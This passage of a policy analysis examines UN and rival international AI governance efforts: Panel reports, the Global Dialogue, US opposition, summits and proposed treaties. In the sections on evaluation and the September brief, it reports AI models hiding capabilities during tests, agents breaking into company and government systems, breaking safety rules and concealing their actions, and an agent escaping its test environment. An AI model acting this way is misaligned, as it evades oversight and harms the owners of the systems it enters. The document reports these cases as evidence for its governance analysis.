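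This means regulators can no longer give passing and failing results equal weight. A model that passes a new test of whether it can break into a network has that ability, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or be hiding it.

Agents add another difficulty because their risk depends on their tools and permissions as well as on the model. A model that is harmless in a chat window may cause harm when it has access to a company's email and payments. When many agents interact, they may also collude or clash in ways that testing each one alone would not reveal.

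The Panel describes three responses. Testers can build realistic environments in which a model has to complete a task, but these cost far more than a quiz. Researchers can look inside a model for signs of deception, but outsiders can do this with a closed model only if its developer gives them deeper access than usual. Companies can monitor models after release, although there is no common standard for doing this without invading users' privacy. All three depend on money or access that the Panel does not have.

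The Panel is sceptical about human oversight as it currently works. Laws and company policies often require it, but nobody has defined it in a way that an inspector could measure. Adding a person to every step does not automatically improve the result. The Panel favours human involvement where uncertainty is high, context matters, or a decision needs ethical judgement.

### Concentration and human rights

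The Panel notes that the United States and China lead in computing power and that private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. A handful of firms therefore decide which safeguards a model has and when it is ready for release. One supplier also has at least 80 per cent of the world market at several stages of making advanced chips. The Panel warns that such concentration could weaken democratic accountability and help authoritarian governments, but this is a forecast based on incentives, and the Panel offers little evidence that this has already happened.

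On human rights, the Panel finds that AI has made it possible to monitor everyone in a population individually, and that many systems that make decisions about people are too opaque for those people to challenge, as in the SyRI case. The chapter covers persuasion at greater length, drawing on experiments. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and careful prompting increased persuasiveness by up to a further 27 per cent. Between 15 and 40 per cent of the claims made by models tuned for persuasion were probably misinformation, but false claims were as persuasive as true ones. One such model moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points.

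These results come from laboratory experiments, whereas voters at home can stop using the AI whenever they like. The Panel is inconsistent about AI's effect on real elections. It refers to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced" by deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made imitations of real people, but in its case studies it is more careful and acknowledges that experts disagree about AI's role. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024, which is not many for a period with so many elections. There is much stronger evidence that AI can change people's minds than that it has changed the result of an election.

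### Children

The Panel discusses children separately because many governance frameworks do not mention them. It cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British watchdog, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025.

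Chatbots pose a different danger because people prefer answers that agree with them and models have learned to flatter, a tendency called sycophancy. This can reinforce paranoid or suicidal thoughts in users who are in distress. The Panel connects sycophancy with several deaths, including that of a 14-year-old boy whose mother testified to the US Congress. Much of this evidence comes from lawsuits that have not established what caused the deaths, but it still justifies concern because so many people now use chatbots for mental health support.

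The Panel does not support keeping children away from AI altogether, because this would deprive them of useful tools for learning and health. A trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye shows how much the design of these tools matters. In maths practice, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than pupils without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave hints and guided them through each step did 127 per cent better. In a later assessment, pupils who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutoring system largely limited this damage.

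### Forty kinds of rule, and little idea which work

Governments and companies already use over 40 types of governance instrument for AI, from binding laws to technical standards and voluntary promises. The Panel finds them fragmented and concentrated among companies. Some instruments have no way to measure results. Others measure only inputs, such as money spent or staff trained, so a company could score well while its products became more dangerous. The Panel fears that governance will become "symbolic" without better measurement.

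The lack of evidence that these instruments work may be the most useful finding for the debate over human rights law, since it applies to impact assessments as much as to ethics codes. It does not show that the instruments fail. The Panel has counted types of instrument but has not compared their effects, so governments cannot use its findings to choose between them.

The governance chapters also come close to prescribing policy, which the Panel is barred from doing. The Panel writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the "most urgent governance shift required" is to regulate how persuasive systems work, not just what they produce. It also suggests that a UN platform would be a promising place for developers, governments and scientists to talk. Few readers would take these as neutral statements of fact, and the suggestion of a UN platform is a little self-serving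 coming from a UN body. The Panel would do better to set out several options with the evidence for each.

### What the Panel could not establish

The Panel acknowledges gaps in the evidence. It cannot say whether gains on individual tasks will add up to faster growth for whole economies. Studies indicate that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the size of this risk is poorly understood. There is no standard way to measure the energy, water and minerals AI uses, from mining to disposal. Most research on how AI affects people looks at a single point in time, so it cannot show what years of use do to a person or a society.

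The evidence on jobs is hard to interpret. In the United States, employment fell by roughly 15 per cent, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that national institutions shape how AI affects work. The difference may instead come from whom the researchers studied, since the American figure covers only young workers. In its list of gaps, the Panel is more cautious and says that current research allows no clear conclusion about the labour market.

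In July the Panel planned briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The brief on governance instruments would address the Panel's most important gap, but the first two briefs the Panel published were on other subjects.

### The September brief on AI agents

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person directed the individual steps. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its assessment, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which drew on disclosures from both companies, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research.

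The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition covers an agent that nobody can stop from sending emails as well as a machine that takes over the world, so the Panel treats severe loss of control as a separate question.

According to Bengio, researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside the laboratory. The accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives two explanations of what went wrong. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that developers' current training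 methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety rules they know about, and hide what they are doing.

Better security would fix the problem described in the first explanation, and any competent company could provide it. If the second explanation is also right, a more capable agent may understand security that works today and plan around it. The Panel therefore concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable systems. It also finds that failures can cross company and national borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This is a good argument for sharing incident reports, which the Advisory Body wanted the policy dialogue to allow but the Compact left out.

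The Panel does not predict severe loss of control or estimate its likelihood or timing, but it also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. That position seems right, because one well-documented incident can show that something is possible but not how often it will happen. The press release makes a stronger claim, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident at a company that had overlooked basic precautions is weak evidence for such a sweeping claim, even with supporting laboratory research.

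In other respects the brief is an improvement on the July report. The Panel reviews how fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, and leaves the choice to decision-makers instead of saying what governments must do. It also published quickly, about two months after the events, but it could do so only because the companies had disclosed what happened and METR had investigated. The Panel would have no power to find out about a similar incident if a developer kept it secret.

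The Panel released the brief as an advance unedited version and promised to post updates. The 21 September version was still current at the end of the month.

### The November brief on AI capacity

A second brief came out on 22 November, the day before an AI safety summit that Barbados hosted with the UN. It is about how countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. The Panel covers open models and local data, and advises countries to start from the problem they want to solve, as Xinhua reported. For countries that mostly buy AI from abroad, perhaps the most practical idea is to develop test questions with native speakers. According to UNIN's summary, this would let a government check how a system performs in its own languages before relying on it.

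The Panel also suggests that countries that adapt open models or build smaller ones can "sidestep many AI risks". This is true of some risks. A health ministry that uses a small model to read eye scans does not have to worry about that model planning a cyberattack. But criminals can still use a frontier model to attack its hospitals, and the July report found that countries in the Global South are especially exposed to such misuse because they have fewer defences. The brief calls for effective guardrails on frontier models before and during their use, but most of the countries it is meant to help have no say over the companies that would have to build those guardrails.

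## The case against a United Nations regime, and the record so far

Only a handful of governments have real leverage over the companies that build frontier models. Opponents of a UN regime conclude that those governments should govern AI, either alone or with a few partners. The most important opponent is the United States, whose officials have made many of the arguments against such a regime.

### Why fewer governments might do better

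American officials usually object first on grounds of sovereignty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he repeated this at a summit in New Delhi five months later. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls the alternative "real AI sovereignty". A respectable democratic argument supports this position, since voters can remove a legislature that writes bad rules for AI but not the General Assembly.

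Kratsios also argued in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". The UN Panel found little evidence of which governance instruments work, which gives his argument some support. As long as nobody knows the right rules, it helps if many countries try different ones, because others can copy whatever succeeds. If every country adopted the same bad rule at once, it would be hard to tell what they had lost, because there would be no country without the rule to compare them with.

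UN bargaining is also slow. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that many of the UN's procedures date from "an era of telegrams". Governments promised a Global Dialogue on AI in September 2024 and first held it in July 2026. Over those 21 months, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete grew about 25-fold, based on the 4.6-month doubling time in the UN Panel's report.

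A forum that works by consensus tends to settle on whatever its least willing member will accept. Suppose three countries want developers to report serious AI incidents within 1, 7 and 30 days respectively, and a fourth wants no deadline. If all four must agree, there will be no deadline, but the first three could agree on 30 days among themselves. Their agreement would not bind the fourth country, however, and the developer may be based there.

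Some opponents worry more about which governments take part. At the UN, governments that censor and monitor their citizens have an equal say in what a text on AI and human rights means. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action* describes how China uses the word "sovereignty" to champion state control while taking an active part in multilateral forums. A repressive government could use a global rule against AI-generated disinformation to ban criticism of its president.

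Finally, most governments have no leading AI developers to regulate. American and Chinese institutions produced 88 per cent of the notable models that the UN Panel counted for 2025. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) finds that advanced chips and computing are concentrated in the same two countries. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover nearly everything that a treaty with 193 parties would, and two governments can negotiate much faster.

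These arguments support different small groups. Countering authoritarian influence would call for a club of democracies, which would exclude China, the country that built a third of those models. But China would have to be a member of any group meant to include the countries that build leading AI. American policy has pursued both approaches, through separate arrangements with allies and with China.

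### From consensus to 117 votes against 2

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted by consensus resolution 79/325, which set the terms for the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. Consensus at the UN means that no state asked for a vote, which doesn't imply that every state approved. The Trump administration was already in office and could have asked for a vote.

The United States made its opposition clear within a month. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Kratsios gave his Security Council speech on 24 September, the day before the UN formally launched the Dialogue. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* reports that he spoke for less than five minutes and said that the United States would lead the world in AI in perpetuity. That expectation gives the US government little reason to want common rules.

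Under the resolution, the Assembly still had to appoint the 40 experts the Secretary-General recommended. It did so in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the Panel itself, although the vote was about a list of names. She called it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate". She wanted the UN to return to its "core missions", including peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

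The Panel may only summarise published research, so it cannot regulate anyone, and this objection describes it wrongly. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what might follow. Lovelace's list of core missions also creates a problem for her argument, since supporters of the regime say that AI belongs at the UN precisely because it affects human rights and security.

The vote shows how isolated Washington was, but it is weaker evidence that other governments are enthusiastic about global rules. Of the UN's 193 members, 72 cast no recorded vote, and those that voted yes agreed to receive a report. The United States lost little by voting no, because two American professors sit on the Panel in a personal capacity and American officials can still read its findings.

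### Washington's position in late 2026

American officials have been more willing to cooperate than the phrase "totally reject" implies. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues. Officials were talking with allies about coordinating responses to certain national security threats.

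One week in September shows both sides of the policy. On the 22nd, President Trump attacked multilateralism at the General Assembly and declared, "There is no global government," according to IANS's *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'* (2026). On the 23rd, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On the 26th, after a three-day summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that they also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

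The United States is therefore willing to discuss specific dangers with a rival and coordinate selectively with friendly countries, but it rejects any new global structure. It also wants other countries to use American AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios traced this approach to Vice President J.D. Vance's attempt in Paris a year earlier to shift the conversation from safety to opportunity.

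### What the Global Dialogue is for

The Global Dialogue is mainly a forum for discussion. Under resolution 79/325, participants discuss international cooperation, compare practices and lessons, and hold open discussions on AI governance. All UN member states can attend, along with companies, researchers and civil society. The UN Panel must present its findings at every meeting, which at least brings scientists and diplomats into the same discussion.

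The resolution provides for meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, and the Assembly has not yet agreed to any after that. The Panel's members serve three-year terms. Participants in a discussion summarised in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) pointed out this mismatch, which could leave the Panel reporting to a forum that no longer exists.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. On either count, far more countries attended than belong to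 any of the rival groups. According to Brookings, the United States took part at working level, without a senior delegation.

Before the meeting, the organisers had asked governments and others what the Dialogue should focus on. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. This difference explains much of what happened next.

### What Geneva produced

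The two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It records their view of the discussion, so no government has to carry anything out. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds promise for sustainable development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
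- Gaps in computing power, data, connectivity and skills still shape which countries benefit, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
- Respect for human rights, and especially the protection of children, "must be considered" throughout the life of an AI system.
- Governing AI takes cooperation between governments, companies and other institutions, and the UN's universal membership makes it well placed to bring them together.

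In 2024, governments had already accepted nearly everything in the co-chairs' summary. The wording on human rights has arguably become weaker since then. Resolution 78/265 called on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. A ministry could consider rights at every stage, as the summary asks, and still use such a system. A co-chairs' summary is a different kind of document from a resolution, but this one was the first chance to build on the 2024 text.

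National statements suggest why the co-chairs could not go further. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. It also found none in the statements of Japan, Türkiye and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law.

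The article concludes that the need for a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions". That is probably true, but silence in a short speech is weak evidence of opposition. Japan is a democracy that has ratified both Covenants and endorsed the OECD's principles, and it most likely had other priorities for its speech. The omissions do show that many governments regard human rights as optional when they talk about AI, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base the regime on human rights.

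Civil society groups had asked for much more. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes their request for human rights due diligence across the whole AI supply chain and for "red lines" prohibiting biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI used for lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. The groups cited resolution 78/265 in support. The four areas of agreement include no prohibitions, no common test for frontier models, no system for reporting incidents, and no plan for what to do if developers lose control of an AI system.

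In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, the groups still welcomed the Dialogue as a beginning. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call it a rare opportunity at a time when other ways for countries to cooperate are disappearing. Two days of speeches by 163 delegations could not have produced a detailed agreement, and the resolution did not ask for one. It would be fairer to judge the Dialogue by whether its second meeting goes further than what everyone already accepted.

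### A summer of rival summits

The Dialogue was one of several meetings in June and July 2026 at which governments tried to shape international AI policy. Brookings compares them.

| Meeting | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica summit, Washington, 25–26 June | A US-led group that grew to 24 signatories | A statement favouring AI growth, signed by the United States and 34 other countries |
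| Global Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July | 163 delegations, companies and civil society | The co-chairs' summary |
| World AI Conference and high-level meeting, Shanghai, 17–20 July | More than 1,400 guests at China's invitation | 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a new organisation |

The G7 also met in June, at Évian in France. The UN's own meetings competed with each other. In the week of the Dialogue, Geneva hosted the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good summit, a separate UN forum on the information society, and the first meeting of a new commission of presidents and technology executives. A small country's delegation would have struggled to cover them all.

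Pax Silica comes closest to the club of like-minded states that American officials prefer. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths, so it is mostly about trade. Its first funding notice offered three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a pilot to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. Several participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what Pax Silica could offer without a public framework or plan.

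Many of its members were more concerned about whether they could rely on American models at all. The US government had put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, and they wanted reassurance that this would not cut off their access. The episode exposes a weakness in the sovereignty argument. When one country controls a technology that dozens of others depend on, its national decisions also govern those countries, which have no vote in them.

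China's answer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders later that year, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. By August 2026 it had a tentative headquarters there, and Chinese officials said work on establishing it was speeding up. China presents the organization as a way to help countries build their own AI and narrow the gap with the leaders, but it had few African signatories and no Western ones. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

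Neither group includes the country that leads the other, so neither can settle what the two main AI powers will do about each other's systems. The smaller groups also have not been noticeably more productive than the UN. They are new, but the UN's Dialogue is just as new.

### The Security Council on 23 September

France, which held the UN Security Council's presidency in September, brought AI to the Council, the only UN body that can bind every member state. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the meeting as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it spreads expertise that people can use to cause cyber, biological or chemical harm.

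It helped that the meeting came just after the UN Panel published its brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government health statistics database.

The heads of two American AI companies asked for international cooperation. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Altman wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and a fast system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to check what models can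 do. Yoshua Bengio, the UN Panel's co-chair, asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report incidents.

The companies benefit from rules they can meet more easily than smaller rivals can. Even so, it is hard to argue that international standards would ruin American AI when the heads of two leading American AI companies are asking for them.

Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or "constrain it with new global governance structure", and invited allies to share in the technology's benefits instead. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its own AI and attacked "petty" cliques that force others to take sides. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

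Russia voted for the Panel in February, but its position was closer to Washington's than that vote suggests. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls on AI, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. A forum on those terms would exclude the companies and campaigners that the Global Dialogue admits, and would give every government a veto.

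### The objections against the record

The sovereignty objection fails if taken literally. The UN cannot impose AI rules on the United States without its consent, because General Assembly resolutions on AI are not legally binding, treaties bind only the states that ratify them, and the United States can veto any Security Council decision. Rules could still reach American companies through foreign markets, because a company that wants to sell in Brazil has to follow Brazilian law. But Brazil can pass that law without the UN's help, and has the sovereign right to do so.

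The regime also shows no sign of having held back innovation. It has produced a preliminary report, two briefs and a conference summary, none of which obliges developers to do anything. Opponents can reasonably worry about later stages, since soft law sometimes becomes binding. That is a reason to oppose a bad treaty if someone drafts one, and a reason for the United States to take part in drafting from the start.

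The complaints about slowness and weak consensus have proved much more accurate. Even a sympathetic account, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), acknowledges that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every member will accept. The Dialogue's results in Geneva support this assessment.

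The evidence on authoritarian influence is mixed. The four areas of agreement do not endorse censorship or surveillance, but the wording on rights is weak enough that a government that practises both could accept it. If the US government fears that China will write the rules, sending junior officials to Geneva seems unlikely to prevent that.

The best argument for small groups is that two countries build most leading models, and the best evidence for it is the US–China incident channel. The two governments went from talks to an agreement without waiting for 191 others. But in the Australian case, an American company's agent got into an Australian government database, and officials in Canberra would not have learned of it through a private line between Washington and Beijing. Countries that build no frontier models can still be affected by them, and they need some way to find out what happened.

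National regulation has its own gaps. The United States is the country best placed to govern frontier AI alone, but it chose, at least on paper, to regulate it lightly. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and, as Brookings notes, does not directly mention testing.

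### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The President of the General Assembly has appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. The UN Panel's first full annual report is due in time to inform the discussion.

This time the co-chairs must hold negotiations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Governments must accept the wording, and any of them may object, so this task is harder than the one in Geneva, where the co-chairs could write down what they had heard. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests using the Panel's work as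 a "scientific compass" for these consultations. It also notes that, by the first co-chairs' account, governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance.

António Guterres, who has promoted the regime since its beginning, leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor may care less about it. The participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing efforts without writing new frameworks.

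### Is a universal forum useful without the leading power?

Supporters of the UN process reply that it can do useful work even if the United States does not take part. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) goes further and argues that the UN must lead. Two older treaties suggest when a regime can and cannot succeed without a major state.

More than 160 countries joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Members destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. The legal trade in the weapon almost disappeared, and for many years the United States largely followed the treaty's rules outside the Korean peninsula. But Russia laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, the United States agreed in 2024 to supply them to Ukraine, and several of Russia's neighbours then decided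 to leave the treaty.

The Kyoto Protocol, also from 1997, set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for richer countries. The United States signed but never ratified it, and China, as a developing country, had no binding limit. The countries that remained bound by their targets met them as a group, but world emissions kept rising. By the protocol's second period, its limits covered only around 15 per cent of world emissions.

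The difference is who controlled what the treaty was meant to change. A country that gave up landmines made its own fields safer whatever the United States did, but a country that cut its emissions could not stop the climate from warming while the largest emitters carried on. On this comparison, limits on frontier AI resemble Kyoto, because a pledge by countries other than the United States and China not to train dangerous models would change very little.

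Much of what the Dialogue discusses is more like the landmine case. A government decides for itself which AI systems its welfare office may buy, whether schools may use chatbots with children, and whether hospitals must report failures. If 100 governments asked suppliers for the same safety evidence, American companies would have a commercial reason to provide it, even without Washington's approval. EJIL: Talk! also identifies access to AI, and the capacity to govern that access, as the theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

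The landmine precedent also shows why a universal forum that requires consensus may be a bad place to draft rules, even if it may help find a coalition that wants them. Canada and its partners wrote the landmine treaty outside the UN's main disarmament talks, where any state could block agreement. They got a strong text by inviting governments that already wanted a ban and letting the others stay away.

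### What would settle the argument

The common understandings due in 2027 will be the first real test. A useful text would commit governments to specific steps that many do not already take, such as using one definition of an AI incident and notifying affected countries of incidents within a set number of days. If the text only repeats the four points from Geneva, the opponents will have been right that universal bargaining on AI produces agreements without content. Signatures alone would not prove them wrong, so it would be necessary to check a year or two later whether governments had changed their laws or purchasing rules.

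The smaller groups should face the same test. It matters whether the United States and China use their incident channel the next time an agent breaks into a foreign system, and whether they tell the country that owns the system. Pax Silica, China's new organisation and the G20 under Britain could each try to agree on a safety rule, and anyone could then compare how long each group took, how strict its rule was and how many members followed it.

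Even this would not prove that the UN had influenced governments, because they might copy European law or give in to American pressure and credit the UN afterwards. Studying countries that belong to none of the smaller groups would reduce this uncertainty. If they started reporting AI incidents soon after the Dialogue took up the subject, but did nothing on similar subjects it had not discussed, the Dialogue would probably deserve some of the credit.

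## The case for binding international limits

Advocates of binding limits think the main problem is that neither the UN nor its smaller rivals can stop a company from training a dangerous model, and that the debate between them overlooks this. A developer can carry out an impact assessment, read the UN Panel's report, and then proceed as planned. Even the Council of Europe's convention, which binds its parties, does not limit how capable a model may become.

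In the United States, inspectors check that nuclear power plants comply with cybersecurity rules. Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons why national rules of this kind would not be enough for AI. AI chips pass through many countries, so governments have to cooperate to find out who has them. The harm from a model can cross borders. And a country that regulates alone may fall behind countries that don't regulate.

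Companies also worry about falling behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not lose out.

### A treaty that applies above a threshold

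The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would let developers build very capable models on condition that public auditors were satisfied. It would work roughly like this:

1. A network of national AI safety institutes sets a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, and revises it as the technology changes.
2. Cloud providers check who their customers are and report how much computing power they use, so that governments know who is approaching the threshold.
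3. Above the threshold, the institutes test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms audit the developer's security and management, including whether its staff take safety seriously.
4. If the institutes decide that the risk is unacceptable, the government concerned must make the developer pause.

The treaty would ideally cover military and government models too. It would have to include the United States and China.

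The proposal sets a clear sanction for developers but names no penalty for a government that refuses to order a pause. Scholefield and colleagues hope that trade and a share in AI's benefits would keep states in the treaty. That may work for countries that buy AI, but it seems much less likely to work for a government that expects a pause to give its rival the lead.

Computing power is only a first filter for finding models that might be dangerous, and people disagree widely about where to set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues compare proposals including a treaty drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, another by Tolga Bilge, a certification scheme from Robert Trager's research group, and a plan from the campaign group PauseAI.

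| Proposal or law | Operations used in training | What applies above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10<sup>21</sup> | International regulation; above 10<sup>24</sup>, only an international consortium may develop the model |
| Bilge | 10<sup>23</sup> | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model; a ban above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Trager's group | 10<sup>24</sup> | Developers need a licence |
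| PauseAI | 10<sup>25</sup> | Test results decide whether development may continue |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | The law presumes systemic risk |
| President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | 10<sup>26</sup> | Developers report to the government |

The highest of these thresholds is 100,000 times the lowest. An AI chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would reach 10<sup>21</sup> operations in about a month. Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> in 100 days would take about 2,900 such chips, and reaching 10<sup>26</sup> in the same time would take about 29,000. The lowest threshold would therefore put many university laboratories under international supervision, while the highest would affect only organisations with large data centres.

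### Red lines

Another approach is to agree on things that AI must never do. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN Panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio. They asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The organisers' examples included letting AI launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human approval.

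The threshold here is a forbidden use or capability rather than a number. The call left governments to choose the exact limits, checks and penalties. Governments look certain to miss the deadline because the next Global Dialogue is not until May 2027.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how binding limits on AI might be enforced. Each member must make the banned conduct a crime under its own law. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, and the members can suspend a violator's rights or take a serious case to the UN Security Council.

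A forbidden ability in an AI model is much harder for inspectors to recognise than nerve gas, because the model may hide it during a test. A ban on a particular use avoids this problem, but inspectors would need access to the systems concerned, and no nuclear power is likely to let foreigners examine its launch software.

Red lines are still probably the easiest kind of limit to negotiate, which is why Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with biological weapons. Governments may agree most readily to ban things they never intended to do, but such a ban could be useful if it made them police their own companies and citizens.

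### Inspectors on the nuclear model

Several proposals would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded under a 1956 statute. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty expanded its role. IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material and visit sites, and the agency's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

Like uranium, AI chips are physical objects that come from a small number of suppliers. Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". An AI agency could keep a register of chips and inspect large data centres. But a data centre also runs ordinary software, so an inspector who counted 30,000 chips would not know what they had been computing. Someone can also copy a trained model onto a few disks and take it elsewhere.

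The nuclear comparison has a bigger weakness. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly requires inspections of countries without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers it recognises accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI treaty would have to inspect the leading powers most closely, which the IAEA has never had to do.

Ho and colleagues draw on international oversight of civil aviation and money laundering as well as nuclear power. Their proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They keep it separate from their proposed scientific commission so that the experts who assess the risks do not also police governments.

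Trager's group offers the best proposal for sanctions. Its proposed agency would certify countries instead of companies, based on whether each government enforced the international standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These restrictions would not depend on the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a penalty. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a study that found treaties more effective when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. Still, the threat of losing access to certified markets would put little pressure on the United States or China unless the other joined.

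### What scientists would have to supply

Under a binding treaty, scientists would have to help set a threshold, agree on how to measure models against it, and make findings that oblige governments to act. Governments have not asked the UN Panel to do any of these things.

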